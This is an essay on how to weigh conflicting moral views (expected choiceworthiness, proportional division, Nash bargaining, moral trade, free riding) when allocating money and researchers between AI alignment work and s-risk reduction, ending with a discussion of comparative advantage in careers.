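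Davis reports a related argument by the philosopher Baker. Any theory has a twin that recommends the same acts but multiplies all the stakes by 1,000. Even if you think the twin is 100 times less likely to be right, it contributes ten times as much to the expected score as the original. Upside- and downside-focused people could each appeal to a twin like this, and then to one with still higher stakes. Someone who adds up scores therefore needs an impartial reason to exclude the inflated versions.

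### What a large background population changes

Tarsney and Thomas also show that average utilitarianism is more sensitive to numbers than it looks. Imagine a background population of *N* individuals with average well-being *z*, whom our choice doesn't affect. Adding *n* people with average well-being *x* raises the overall average by

*n*(*x* − *z*)/(*N* + *n*).

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is roughly *n*(*x* − *z*)/*N*, which grows in proportion to the number of new people. In practice, average utilitarianism then works like critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above a fixed level, here *z*.

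Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background population is much larger than the present human population, because it includes past people and animals, and perhaps aliens. If the example also includes a background of 10^15 past animals with an average well-being of 0, raising the ten billion people from 1 to 2 lifts the average by 0.00001. Adding a trillion people at 1.5 lifts it by about 0.0015, roughly 150 times as much.

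Tarsney and Thomas's result strengthens the case for caring about the distant future, because it leaves fewer theories that give little weight to how many people are affected. It doesn't show that a large future would be good. Under average utilitarianism, new people improve the world only if they are better off than the background average, so a future full of misery would be terrible. Tarsney and Thomas also find that several egalitarian views start to resemble prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off. People who hold those views have a reason to care more about preventing bad futures, though perhaps much less than a downside-focused person would.

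The result holds only if the background population is large enough relative to the populations being compared. If the future contained far more individuals than the past, the effect of adding more would level off near *x* − *z*. A large background also makes no difference on narrow person-affecting views.

### Giving each view a share

Someone who distrusts these sums can instead divide the budget in proportion to their credences, with 70% for alignment work and 30% for the targeted measure. This division scores +6.7 and +0.5, so it is a robustly positive package. The method needs no common scale, and it gives an unlikely theory only a small share of the budget, however high its stakes.

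Dividing the budget in proportion to credence doesn't always produce a package, though, because the targeted measure's share may be too small to offset the harm the rest could do. If the person's credence in the downside-focused view were 15%, the targeted measure would get 15% of the money, and the budget as a whole could still do 0.25 units of harm on that view.

Proportional division can also waste money. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people wrongs them. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. She would do better to give everything to malaria prevention, which both theories rank above doing nothing, although neither ranks it first.

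Under the proposed solution, the Moral Marketplace Theory, Jane imagines an agent for each theory, gives each agent a proportional share of her money, and asks which deals would leave both better off by their own standards. In the two-project example, the agents have no deal to make, because moving money either way helps one view and hurts the other, so the targeted measure keeps its 30%. But if a third project scored +7 and +2, both agents would gain by putting 80% of the money into it and 20% into alignment work, since this split scores +7.6 and +1.4.

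When several deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among them with a method from the mathematician John Nash. It picks the deal with the largest product of gains, where a gain is the improvement over a fallback, meaning what happens if the agents can't agree. Nash proved that it is the only method that satisfies four conditions:

- Changing the units of anyone's scores makes no difference.
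- No other available deal is better for one side and at least as good for the other.
- Agents with identical scores and fallbacks come out equally well.
- Removing a deal that the agents wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

The first condition means that agents can bargain without an exchange rate between their theories. The method multiplies gains from different theories, so if we multiplied all the downside scores by 1,000, the product would grow by the same factor for every possible deal and the best deal would not change. This counts against the suggestion in Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to these rules, that multiplying the gains brings back the problem of comparing theories.

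### The fallback decides

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt studied a version in which more credible theories have more bargaining power. If a share *t* of the budget goes to the targeted measure and the fallback is doing nothing, this version maximises

(10 − 11*t*)^0.7 × (5*t* − 1)^0.3.

The maximum is at a share of about 41%, which is 30% of the way from the smallest share that helps the downside-focused view to the largest that helps the upside-focused view. This budget scores about +5.5 and +1.1 under the two views.

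| Rule | Share for the targeted measure | Upside-focused score | Downside-focused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, *k* below 5.1 | 0% | 10 | −1 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, *k* above 5.1 | 100% | −1 | 4 |
| Variance normalisation, two options | 0% | 10 | −1 |
| Proportional division | 30% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Nash bargaining, doing nothing as fallback | 41% | 5.5 | 1.1 |

The 41% depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens if the agents fail to agree. *Metanormative Methods* considers three fallbacks. If disagreement leads to paralysis, nothing is done. If each agent spends its own share, the money is divided proportionally and the answer is 30%. If the most credible theory takes over, everything is spent on alignment. The targeted measure then gets nothing, because an upside-focused agent could only lose by agreeing to any other split. As Rethink Priorities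 acknowledges, bargaining between theories in one person's head is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the bargaining failed.

If the benchmark for bargaining is doing nothing, every theory has a veto, even one the person almost rejects. If their credence in the downside-focused view fell to 1%, the targeted measure would still get about 21% of the budget, and its share would drop to zero only when the credence did. Giving an almost rejected view that much influence is close to the fanaticism that bargaining was supposed to prevent. Someone who wants a package might still choose this benchmark because robust positivity uses it too, but robust positivity has the same weakness, since its results depend heavily on which views a person decides to take seriously.

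The result also depends on which decisions people make together, a difficulty that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. A foundation that considered alignment work and the targeted measure separately, with doing nothing as the fallback, would fund neither, because each could do harm on one of the two views. It would reach the 41% split only if it considered them together. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should bargain over all the plans they can decide on at the time. That works well for a foundation setting one annual budget, but is harder to apply when a foundation decides on grants throughout the year.

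Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because bargaining can recommend choosing at random. Kaczmarek and colleagues face this problem with indivisible choices, such as whether to push one man in front of a trolley to save two others. One option is to draw lots with odds that match the decision-maker's credences, which one of the three philosophers finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". Another is to choose the action most likely to win such a draw.

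The moral parliament, an older proposal, has a similar problem. Imaginary delegates represent each moral view in proportion to the person's credence in it and vote on what to do. Under simple majority voting, the 70% bloc would put the whole budget into alignment work. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord suggested letting each option win with a probability equal to its share of the vote, which gives the larger bloc a reason to negotiate.

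### Trying the rules on larger budgets

In 2024 Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, which lets people test such rules on 19 invented charitable projects. A worldview in the tool combines a moral theory with positions on questions such as which animals count, how much future people matter and how much risk to take. Each project has scores for whom it helps and how, the scale of its effects, and its chances of achieving nothing or backfiring. The user chooses how many delegates each worldview gets and which rule to apply.

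The organisation used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism community in the tool. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians, who value preventing suffering but not creating pleasure. The delegates divided money among nine projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the worldview with the most delegates | Mostly projects against global catastrophes |
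| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest mix |

The delegates and projects were the same each time, so the rule alone produced these differences. The survey recorded the moral view each person identified with most, so it measures disagreement between people, not each person's uncertainty. About a sixth of the delegates were negative utilitarians, but none of the nine projects was a targeted measure against s-risks, so the exercise doesn't test Gloor's package.

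Some rules also depend on arbitrary choices. In the tool's version of approval voting, delegates approve any budget that gives them at least 80% of what their ideal budget would. With this threshold, upside-focused delegates in the two-project example would accept at most 18% for the targeted measure and downside-focused delegates at least 84%, so the 70% bloc would win. With a 40% threshold, both groups would approve giving the measure around 53%. Davis points out that there is no natural place to set this threshold.

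Rethink Priorities also made a Portfolio Builder, which deals with attitudes to risk instead of moral theories. It divides money among global health, animal welfare and existential risk, using the user's estimates of how quickly returns diminish and how likely each kind of work is to succeed, do nothing or do harm. Maximising expected value usually puts most, and often all, of the money into existential risk. In one example, a modest aversion to making no difference, weaker than in Buchak's example of squaring probabilities, moved the whole budget to global health and animal welfare.

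The Portfolio Builder assumes that successes and failures in one area are independent of those in another. A model of this kind would therefore undervalue a measure against near misses if the measure helps most when alignment work does harm.

### Uncertainty about the rules themselves

Davis used the Moral Parliament Tool to argue that the rule for combining views may matter more than the views. With the same credences and facts, any one of global health, animal welfare or global catastrophic risks could receive from 75% to nearly 100% of the money, depending on the rule. Adding a pest management project to a list of nine projects also changed the results substantially under the Borda method, which scores each option by how many others it ranks above and below.

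Davis thinks the evidence for any particular rule for weighing moral views is weak. Philosophers began to study the question in detail only around 2000, and they mostly argue by showing that rival rules have counterintuitive results. Effective altruists distrust a single randomised trial until others repeat it, and Davis considers a persuasive philosophical argument weaker evidence than a single trial. He concludes that nobody should be confident that one cause is best, and sees this as a reason to diversify.

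The exercise shows how far the rules can diverge, but not how often they do in real decisions. The projects were invented, and the tool's designers chose the default scales partly to give intuitive rankings. In a later review of its tools, Rethink Priorities reported that whether the rules agree depends on the details. Davis also accepts that people can still rule out a charity that does the same job as another but less efficiently.

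Rethink Priorities now applies this approach to real donations through its Cross-Cause Fund. The fund launched in May 2026 and has distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*. Its model scores charitable funds under several worldviews, combines the scores using several rules, and averages the resulting budgets, weighting each by the organisation's credence in the rule that produced it. The model began with nine rules and, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, now uses six.

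Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which the choice of rule greatly changes the allocation. A donor with $10 million has 20% credence in a worldview where expected values are taken at face value, and 80% in one where the most optimistic outcomes are discounted. Under the first, Sentinel Bio, a fund for preventing biological catastrophes, scores about 10^31, because preventing extinction could save so many future lives. Under the second, it scores about −5 × 10^29, and GiveWell, a global health fund, is preferable with a score of about 20,000. Proportional division gives GiveWell $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives everything to Sentinel Bio, even though the donor has 80% credence in the worldview where funding it is harmful.

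Proportional division doesn't produce a package that does good on both worldviews here either, because on the sceptical worldview no amount of GiveWell's work could make up for harm that large. A donor who insisted on such a package would have to find something that reduced the harm, or fund neither side's bets on astronomical stakes.

Averaging the rules gives a moderate answer in the two-project example. If the person gives equal credence to variance normalisation, proportional division and Nash bargaining with doing nothing as the fallback, the targeted measure gets about 24%, just enough to make the package robustly positive. But averaging is itself a rule, much like proportional division applied to methods instead of moral views. The person could be uncertain about that rule too, and it isn't obvious where this regress should stop.

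A commenter on the fund's launch said that several of the researchers had previously advocated for animal welfare, and worried that a model with so many subjective choices might reflect their preferences. Davis replied that the organisation publishes its assumptions so that people can challenge specific choices. A model for alignment work and s-risks would raise the same worry, especially about the choice of scale and fallback.

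### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in effective altruism and already divides money between moral views. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe its policy, called worldview diversification, as splitting credence among worldviews that combine moral and empirical positions, and giving some resources to each. They see this as an apparent case of proportional division involving billions of dollars. They also call the policy's rationale somewhat imprecise and point out that no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported the practice.

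People who maximise expected choiceworthiness would object that proportional shares are right only by coincidence. Kaczmarek and colleagues support dividing the money but would allow deals, because separate budgets can pay for work that cancels out. When announcing its Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities criticised the wider habit of setting a budget for each cause before looking for the best projects within it. How much money a project gets can then depend on the rough reputation of its whole cause, and the budget may stay the same after the best opportunities have gone.

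The funding that downside-focused views receive can depend heavily on whether a funder treats them as a separate worldview. If a funder gives longtermism half its budget and has 30% credence in downside-focused views within longtermism, a separate share in proportion to credence would be 15% of the total budget. If all longtermist views instead share one budget and its managers judge projects by upside-focused standards, targeted measures against s-risks could get nothing.

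## Cooperation between people with different values

A donor who is certain of a downside-focused view can't use moral uncertainty to justify funding work that mainly serves upside-focused views. But other people control most of the money and employ most of the researchers, so the donor may achieve more of their own goals by helping those people with theirs in exchange for help.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) has serious reservations about space colonisation but is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it a lot. He hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering. He thinks compromise makes sense even for someone who gives other people's goals no moral weight.

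### Trade between moral views

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that becomes possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farmed animals, while Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he will accept a small inconvenience to get several hundred dollars a year for the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

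People can trade even when they want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both would prefer that the whole $2,000 went to Oxfam, so they could agree to give it there instead. This deal can work even if each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other's. Each then believes that the two political donations together help their side as much as a single $500 donation to their own lobbyists would. They should both accept the deal if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as it does with their own lobbyists.

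According to Ord, the main obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet. She can check occasionally, or they can both put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. No contract can guarantee that, and Paul may not know it himself.

Funders of AI research who trade support would also find it hard to prove that the deal changed their plans. Suppose an upside-focused funder pays for research on surrogate goals in return for a downside-focused donor's support for alignment work. Receipts can show that both paid, but either might have funded the same work anyway. *Counterfactual Trust* describes a related problem with compromise charities. If a downside-focused donor gives $1 million to a project that both sides like but that can only use a fixed amount, other funders may move $1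 million of their own to something the donor dislikes.

Groups with opposed values can also do better by compromising than by fighting for control. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. If they fight, each side has a 50% chance of gaining complete control. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so each side's expected value is 50. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The two sides could therefore agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those that matter least to the ecologists, who might still get about 60% of what they want. Each side would then get about 60 for certain, which is more than the 50 it could expect from fighting.

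Upside- and downside-focused people might gain even more from cooperating. Suppose each side has an even chance of deciding how humanity uses space. The upside-focused side would create Gloor's flawed paradise, which it values at 9.8, and the downside-focused side would leave space empty. If they fight, the upside-focused side can expect a value of 4.9, and the downside-focused side can expect half the suffering of a flawed paradise. If 5% of the resources were enough to prevent all the suffering in a flawed paradise, they could agree to settle space and use 5% of the resources to do so. The upside-focused side would get 9.5, and the downside-focused side would get a future without suffering.

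Some agents would still rather fight. Tomasik imagines one whose utility rises with the square of its resources. Half the universe is worth only a quarter as much to this agent as the whole, so it prefers an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half.

### Free riding

People with different values can fail to cooperate even if none of them is selfish. Suppose two funders, Ann and Ben, can each pay for one project. Each has their own project, which does 3 units of good on their own view and none on the other's. Either could instead fund a shared project, which does 2 units of good on both views each time someone funds it. The table gives Ann's total and then Ben's.

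| | Ben funds his own project | Ben funds the shared project |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann funds her own project** | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Ann funds the shared project** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |

Ann gets one more unit by funding her own project, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. If both fund their own projects, they get 3 units each instead of the 4 they would get by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do. Free riding means leaving others to pay for something you value too.

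Behmer (2020), in *Effective altruism and free riding*, argues that people trying to do good are nearly always in this situation. In his example, a total utilitarian prefers AI safety and an environmentalist prefers conservation, but both also value work on climate change. As with Ann and Ben, each values their favorite cause 50% more than the shared one. If both funded climate work, each would achieve a third more by their own values than if they funded their favorite causes separately.

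Behmer thinks effective altruists mostly cooperate with each other but free-ride on everyone else. The movement's standard advice is to look for neglected causes that are important by your own values. Someone who follows it will tend to avoid working on climate change because many others already do. There may be some free riding within the movement too. Behmer suggests that members may spend too little on things that benefit everyone, such as shared infrastructure and norms of honesty, and too much on projects that some members consider harmful, such as those that change the size of the population. Alignment work that raises s-risks could be another example.

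80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* (2018) had already warned against "single-player" analysis, which treats other people's actions as fixed and so misses opportunities for trade. But a commenter from the organisation doubted that the problem Behmer described was common. If each funder thinks their own cause is ten times as valuable as the shared one, it is usually better for each to fund their own. The commenter counted roughly four schools of donors in effective altruism, too few for cooperation to make up for a tenfold difference.

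Let *v* be the value of a funder's own project to that funder, and *s* the value of the shared project to each of *n* funders. Each funder is tempted to fund their own project if *v* is greater than *s*, but they all do better by funding the shared project if *ns* is greater than *v*. If *v* is 20, *s* is 2 and there are four funders, cooperating gives each of them 8 instead of 20, so they should fund their own projects.

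Behmer replied that this depends on constant returns. Suppose instead that the value of a cause grows with the logarithm of its funding, and that two funders with equal budgets each care ten times as much about their own cause as about a shared one. Acting separately, each gives about 5% of its budget to the shared cause, but both would be better off if each gave about 9%. They would still gain from cooperating, though perhaps not enough to justify the trouble of negotiating.

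Another commenter thought longtermists would give up too much by compromising with supporters of ordinary charities, whose projects do little harm by longtermist standards, but that cooperation mattered more between a committed total utilitarian and a committed negative utilitarian, because one side's best project might be terrible for the other. These two also have a better chance of making a deal than Behmer's total utilitarian has with the climate movement, which can't decide as a group to return a favor. Longtermist funders are few enough to notice what the others do and respond. Behmer isn't sure that free riding is a mistake, because it may be the best anyone can do if everybody else does it and changing that would be hard.

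Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a far larger group. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they could fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and cares almost nothing about other people's simulations. If they all switch from simulations to the shared good, each person loses one galaxy of simulations but gains a million galaxies of the shared good, which makes everyone 1,000 times better off.

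Each person would still prefer to keep their own simulations while the others switched. Governments solve this today by taxing people. Forethought tentatively favors spreading power widely while keeping some way to make everyone contribute. It found voluntary contracts surprisingly hard to design, because even with advanced technology people might change their own values to avoid paying. The large gains also depend on what people want, because coordination wouldn't increase spending on shared goods if people always spent a fixed share of their money on them, whatever the price.

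Two groups have less to gain from trade than a million individuals do. Forethought calculates that if each group controls a galaxy and values every extra unit of resources equally, trade can at most about double what each gets, even if they find a use for both galaxies that is nearly ideal on both views. The deal over flawed paradise nearly doubles what the upside-focused side gets.

### Reasons to help views one doesn't hold

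In a 2023 appeal to alignment researchers, Gloor gives several reasons for people who aren't committed to suffering-focused views to give them some weight. Some people haven't decided what they would value after careful reflection. Others might accept a norm of helping other people's values when they can do a lot of good with little sacrifice, and of avoiding serious harm to those values when the sacrifice is reasonable. Gloor argues that people who want a vast future should take reasonable precautions against causing s-risks by accident, just as people who want many children should take reasonable precautions so that none of them ends up predictably unhappy.

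This norm supports a package only if the package requires a fairly small sacrifice. In the earlier example, upside-focused people gave up about 2.5% of the value of alignment research, which many of them could accept as a reasonable precaution. If offsetting the possible harm took half the budget, the norm wouldn't require it.

Gloor's other reason is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different values, most of them too far away to contact. Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what it would be evidence for. On this theory, helping other people's values is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and some of them will be helping one's own values. Suppose Ann and Ben live in distant galaxies, each cares about the shared project wherever it happens, and there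 is a probability *p* that they make the same choice. Ann expects 2 + 2*p* from funding the shared project and 5 − 2*p* from funding her own, so she should choose the shared one if *p* is above three quarters. With a huge number of agents, a much weaker connection could be enough, and Forethought suggests that even a 1% correlation might matter a lot. Causal decision theorists reject the argument because Ann's choice has no effect on Ben's. Gloor thinks it supports modest cooperation more strongly than all-out cooperation, because we may be thinking about the idea wrongly, or misjudging what distant agents want and what we are best placed to provide, which leaves little to gain from going beyond the easiest and most obvious ways of helping.

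In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor also suggested a norm that would remove the incentive to free-ride. People would all promote the views they might hold after long reflection, weighted by how likely people are to settle on each, rather than their own current views. If Ann and Ben think reflection is equally likely to lead to either of their views, each of them values Ann's project at 1.5, Ben's project at 1.5 and the shared project at 2. Both then prefer the shared project whatever the other does. The norm would also save people time working out their own position.

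Gloor adds that everyone would need to know what each view implies in practice and roughly where reflection leads. People may disagree about where it leads. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres will still be close, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. Each side would also be tempted to predict that reflection favors its own view, so a community might argue about these predictions instead of about population ethics.

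### Common ground

Cooperation is easier when people with different values already support the same project. Ajantaival argues that preventing s-risks is good on virtually every view, other things being equal. People who think mainly in terms of duties or virtues can also want to prevent vast disasters that leave many victims badly off, even if they reject suffering-focused ethics.

Ajantaival recommends working towards measurable, widely supported goals that should also make s-risks less likely, such as promoting cooperation. People would probably resist work on s-risks if it seemed to take resources away from other important problems. This approach builds on the work of the s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann, and Ajantaival uses Baumann's 2019 comparison with general health advice.

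Shared projects need less trust than a trade, because each side believes in the work for its own reasons. But each side may leave the other to pay for it, as Ann and Ben would. A community that funded only shared projects might also miss larger gains, since an even split between alignment work and a targeted measure did better than the compromise project in the earlier example.

### Whose views count

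Gloor would give more weight to value systems held by many people or by potential allies, and is mainly thinking of people we can interact with. Behmer similarly points out that the gains from cooperation come from working with people who control resources. Animals and future generations control none, so a bargain reflects their interests only if someone taking part in it cares about them. The same would be true of the victims of a future s-risk, so cooperation can't replace moral concern for them.

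A commenter objected that the neglect of future generations matters far more than cooperation among people alive today. Behmer answered that if a cooperative portfolio is better on every participant's view, longtermists can't lose by joining it, and neither can the future people they care about. This answer works only if reaching an agreement takes few resources.

Even among people with resources, it isn't clear how much weight each view should get. Tomasik expects power to decide this, whatever we think is fair, because each side can refuse any deal that is worse for it than continuing to compete. A small movement that expects to grow also shouldn't settle too early for too little, much as the founders of a promising company might refuse a low offer.

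Gloor's reflection norm would give more weight to good arguments and less to how many people currently hold each view. Suppose 10% of a community holds downside-focused views now, but 30% would after careful reflection. In the earlier two-project example, giving the targeted measure 10% of the budget might leave the portfolio harmful on the downside-focused view, while giving it 30% would make the portfolio good on both views. But reflection might also lower the share. Gloor's impression in 2018 was that people who study population ethics come to hold upside-focused views, or at least views strongly opposed to extinction, more often than downside-focused ones.

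The current number of supporters on each side is easier to check than predictions about what people would value after reflection, but using it gives each side a reason to recruit. If both sides spend money winning converts from each other, their efforts may cancel out, like Rebecca's and Christopher's donations. Tomasik thinks this depends on how they persuade people. Manipulation only moves power from one group to another, but honest arguments help anyone who wants to be better informed, so two groups that argue well can both do good even if neither gains members.

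### Threats

If each side's share depends on what would happen without a deal, a side can get more by making that outcome worse for the other. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether Bob agrees or refuses, he will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who make them freely.

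Threats are particularly dangerous from a downside-focused perspective. Forethought points out that if suffering matters much more than happiness, most of the future's value could disappear even if people used only a small fraction of its resources to carry out threats. It recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so has some drawbacks, but admits it has not studied the subject closely. There is little public writing on threats, partly because discussing them can make them more likely. Surrogate goals might make some threats less harmful, but agents would still need a reason not to make threats.

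Moral trade can also reward bad behavior without any explicit threat. Ord mentions someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. A donor could fund reckless AI projects to get paid for withdrawing. Ord doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering deals in areas where offers clearly made things worse. But a community can't easily stop offering deals to someone who can cause a catastrophe. It would probably do better to refuse from the start to pay people for stopping harm they started in order to get paid.

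### Why not raise the risk of extinction?

On strongly downside-focused views, an empty universe might be better than a flawed paradise. Gloor nevertheless concluded that downside-focused people should not increase extinction risk, and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering. Ajantaival also looks for common ground only among ways of reducing s-risks that don't promote extinction.

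Gloor thinks morality includes duties to respect other people's goals and care about their welfare. Even if someone's concern for welfare is downside-focused, human extinction would still end nearly everyone's plans for themselves, their families and their communities. It would also destroy what upside-focused people value most, so anyone who worked towards it could hardly expect their help in preventing s-risks. Trying to cause extinction might not even reduce suffering, since most large catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild a worse civilisation.

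The argument that cooperating earns help in return is weakest when someone could act in secret. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer. A duty to respect other people's goals would still apply in such cases. Someone who accepts evidential cooperation has another reason to keep the deal, since breaking it in secret would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere are secretly breaking theirs.

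## Comparative advantage and the individual's choice

Upside- and downside-focused people can agree on how much of each kind of work to do without deciding who should do it. Alignment and s-risk research compete for some of the same few people, so the community could lose a lot by giving a job to the wrong person.

### Giving up the least

Suppose Ana can produce 10 units of alignment work a year or 6 units of s-risk work, and Ben can produce 2 units of alignment work or 4 of s-risk work. Ana is better at both. But if the community wants one of them to work on s-risks, it should ask Ben, because he would give up only 2 units of alignment work, while she would give up 10.

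| Who works on s-risks | Alignment work | S-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 4 |
| Ana | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 10 |

Ben has a comparative advantage in s-risk work because he gives up less other valuable work to do it than Ana would. Suppose the community wants 4 units of s-risk work. Ana could produce them in eight months and spend the rest of the year on alignment, while Ben worked on alignment all year. Together they would produce about 5.3 units of alignment work. If Ben did the s-risk work instead, they would produce 10.

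The community can't use comparative advantage to work out how much s-risk work it needs. If it needed 7 units, Ben couldn't supply them alone, and Ana should spend half her year helping him.

People often confuse comparative advantage with being the best at something. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* describes job applicants at the Centre for Effective Altruism who were the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database and concluded that they should stay in their jobs, without considering how much anyone needed the result. A commenter quotes an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook, in which the basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn twice as fast as his neighbour Kaitlyn. He would give up $30,000 from a television commercial to do it, while she would give up $50 in wages, so she should mow the lawn.

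Comparative advantage also differs from personal fit, which is how productive someone would be in a job compared with other people likely to take it. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, Carlie would do 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would do 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, both should work there. But if there is only one useful job of each kind, Dave should do research, because the total is then 8 units instead of 6. This is true even though his personal fit is better in outreach, where he is 57% as productive as Carlie, than in research, where the figure is 50%.

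Economists usually define comparative advantage by what a person gives up per unit produced, and on that measure Carlie has the advantage in research. She gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Dave gives up 4. This measure is right if people can divide their time freely and outreach has room for both. Carlie could then do Dave's one unit of research in half a year, and together they would produce 7.5 units of outreach instead of 7. When each job needs one full-time person, the total that someone gives up by taking the job matters more. Ben has the advantage in s-risk work on both measures.

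### Should alignment researchers work on s-risks?

In 2023 Gloor told alignment researchers that they might have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks, because they best understand how powerful AI systems work. The first s-risk researchers entered the field because of their moral views, and Gloor thought that even the most experienced of them knew much less about current AI models than alignment researchers did.

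This evidence suggests that alignment researchers are like Ana, who is better than Ben at s-risk work. It doesn't show that they would give up little alignment work by switching to it, because the same knowledge makes them good at alignment. Gloor thinks the two kinds of work need similar skills, and the more similar the skills are, the less they help us decide who should do which job. Ana would have a comparative advantage in s-risk work only if she could produce more than 20 units of it a year, since Ben produces twice as much s-risk work as alignment work.

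Gloor's claim could still be true of many people. If a safeguard requires detailed knowledge of how a model works internally, Ben might not be able to produce it, and the community would have to ask Ana or go without it. Alignment researchers also differ in how much they would give up by leaving their current projects, and someone whose project would go almost as well without them would give up little.

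Gloor recognised that the choice depends on opportunity costs, as well as on people's motivation, their values and whether they think s-risk work can succeed. He was appealing mainly to researchers who like to think about overall strategy rather than specialise deeply in one problem. He thought researchers who already had concrete ideas for reducing s-risks almost certainly had a comparative advantage. Already having ideas makes them easier to develop, but the researcher might still have something more valuable to do.

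He also made a narrower claim, that alignment researchers are well placed to notice when a promising way to reduce s-risks appears. This is easier to defend because noticing takes them so little time. Ana already follows the latest research, so she might need only a week a year to consider what it means for s-risks, and would lose about 0.2 units of alignment work. Ben might need half a year to catch up, and would lose 2 units of s-risk work. Ana doesn't have to act on what she finds herself. As 80,000 Hours points out, information is more valuable in a community because other members can use it.

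The gap in skills between alignment and s-risk work has probably narrowed since 2023. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk helped discover emergent misalignment, and OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on the work. The Center planned to hire up to three more empirical researchers in 2026 and to collaborate with outside researchers who study AI personas. An alignment researcher can therefore contribute to s-risk work without leaving their field.

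### The portfolio approach

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, recommends that people who work with a community take a portfolio approach to choosing a job. It has three steps:

1. List the best opportunities open to the whole community.
2. Work out roughly how the community should divide its people among them.
3. Ask what you can do to move the community towards that division.

Someone who instead treats other people's actions as fixed may avoid an important job because somebody else would take it. 80,000 Hours thinks this overlooks what that other person would do if the job were already filled.

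Suppose Amy takes a job worth 10 units, and there is an 80% chance that Bob would otherwise have taken it and done it equally well. Counting only the job itself, Amy adds 2 units in expectation. But if Bob does other work worth 6 units instead, she also adds 80% of that, or 4.8 units, for a total of 6.8.

The value of Bob's other work depends on Amy's moral view. If she is downside-focused and her taking an s-risk job frees him to do alignment work, she may not know whether his work is good or bad. If his work could be worth anything from −1 to 2 on her view, her total contribution is between 1.2 and 3.6 units. She still does good in this example, but much less than she would if she and Bob shared values.

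The portfolio approach also requires people to respond to each other's choices. If Dave will work in outreach regardless, a second person there adds nothing, so Carlie should do research, where she adds 2 units. According to 80,000 Hours, people respond more when information about the community's needs spreads well, when they are willing to act on it, and when they agree about what is best.

Upside- and downside-focused people often disagree about what is best. If a downside-focused researcher leaves s-risk work for an alignment job that suits her better, she can't assume that an upside-focused colleague will take her place. An explicit agreement would make her move safer.

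No one can compare every person with every job, so 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the job that looks best in isolation and then adjusting for any evidence about comparative advantage. One way to get evidence is to ask employers how large a donation they would accept in place of your work, and how large a donation they would accept in place of the next-best candidate's work.

Suppose an s-risk organisation would accept $300,000 a year instead of Ana and $150,000 instead of the next-best candidate. An alignment organisation would accept $600,000 instead of her and $550,000 instead of its next-best candidate. Ana adds $150,000 a year more than the next-best candidate at the first and $50,000 more at the second, so she should lean towards the s-risk job, even though the alignment organisation values her work twice as highly.

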